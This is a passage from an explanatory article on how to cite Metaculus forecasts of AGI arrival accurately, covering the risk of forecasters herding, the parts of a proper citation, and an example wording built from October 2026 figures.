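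Another objection is that the forecasts influence one another. *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI*, an EA Forum post, describes people interested in near-term AGI as "just saying increasingly small numbers to each other". The post is about that community in general, but the concern applies to Metaculus. Its users read articles that quote its medians and may move their forecasts towards the published date, and the next article may then present the result as new evidence. 80,000 Hours finds that every group it reviewed has shortened its estimates, but this is weaker evidence if the groups read each other. However, the numbers have not always shrunk, since the weak AGI date moved later for a year and a half up to July 2026.

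The dates are worth quoting to show whether expecting AGI within ten years is a fringe opinion, but they are of little use for choosing between plans for 2029 and plans for 2031.

### What an accurate citation contains

A writer needs to give the question, its main conditions, the day of the reading, the median with its probability, both quartiles and some idea of who the forecasters are. This takes three sentences. Using the October 2026 figures from Metaculus, a citation of the general AI question might read:

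On 26 October 2026, users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave a 50% chance that by November 2030 a developer will have announced an AI system that can pass a two-hour Turing test, assemble a complicated model car, and score 90% on tests of academic knowledge and programming. They gave a 25% chance that this will happen by March 2028, and a 25% chance that it will happen after October 2036 or never. Anyone can submit a forecast, and about 1,900 people have.

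Giving dates to the month is precise enough, because Metaculus records the forecast curve coarsely. For the weak AGI question, a writer would give a median of September 2027 with quartiles of September 2026 and November 2029, and would have to include the 1984 video game among the conditions. The writer should also mention that the first quartile has already passed, or readers may take it for a misprint.

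A headline such as "Metaculus users see even odds of 'general AI' by late 2030" is short but still shows that the date is not a prediction of arrival. If the article describes a trend, it should compare forecasts from the same question and include one that runs against the trend. For general AI, that could be "earlier than July's forecast of October 2032, but still later than the April 2030 forecast made in early 2025".
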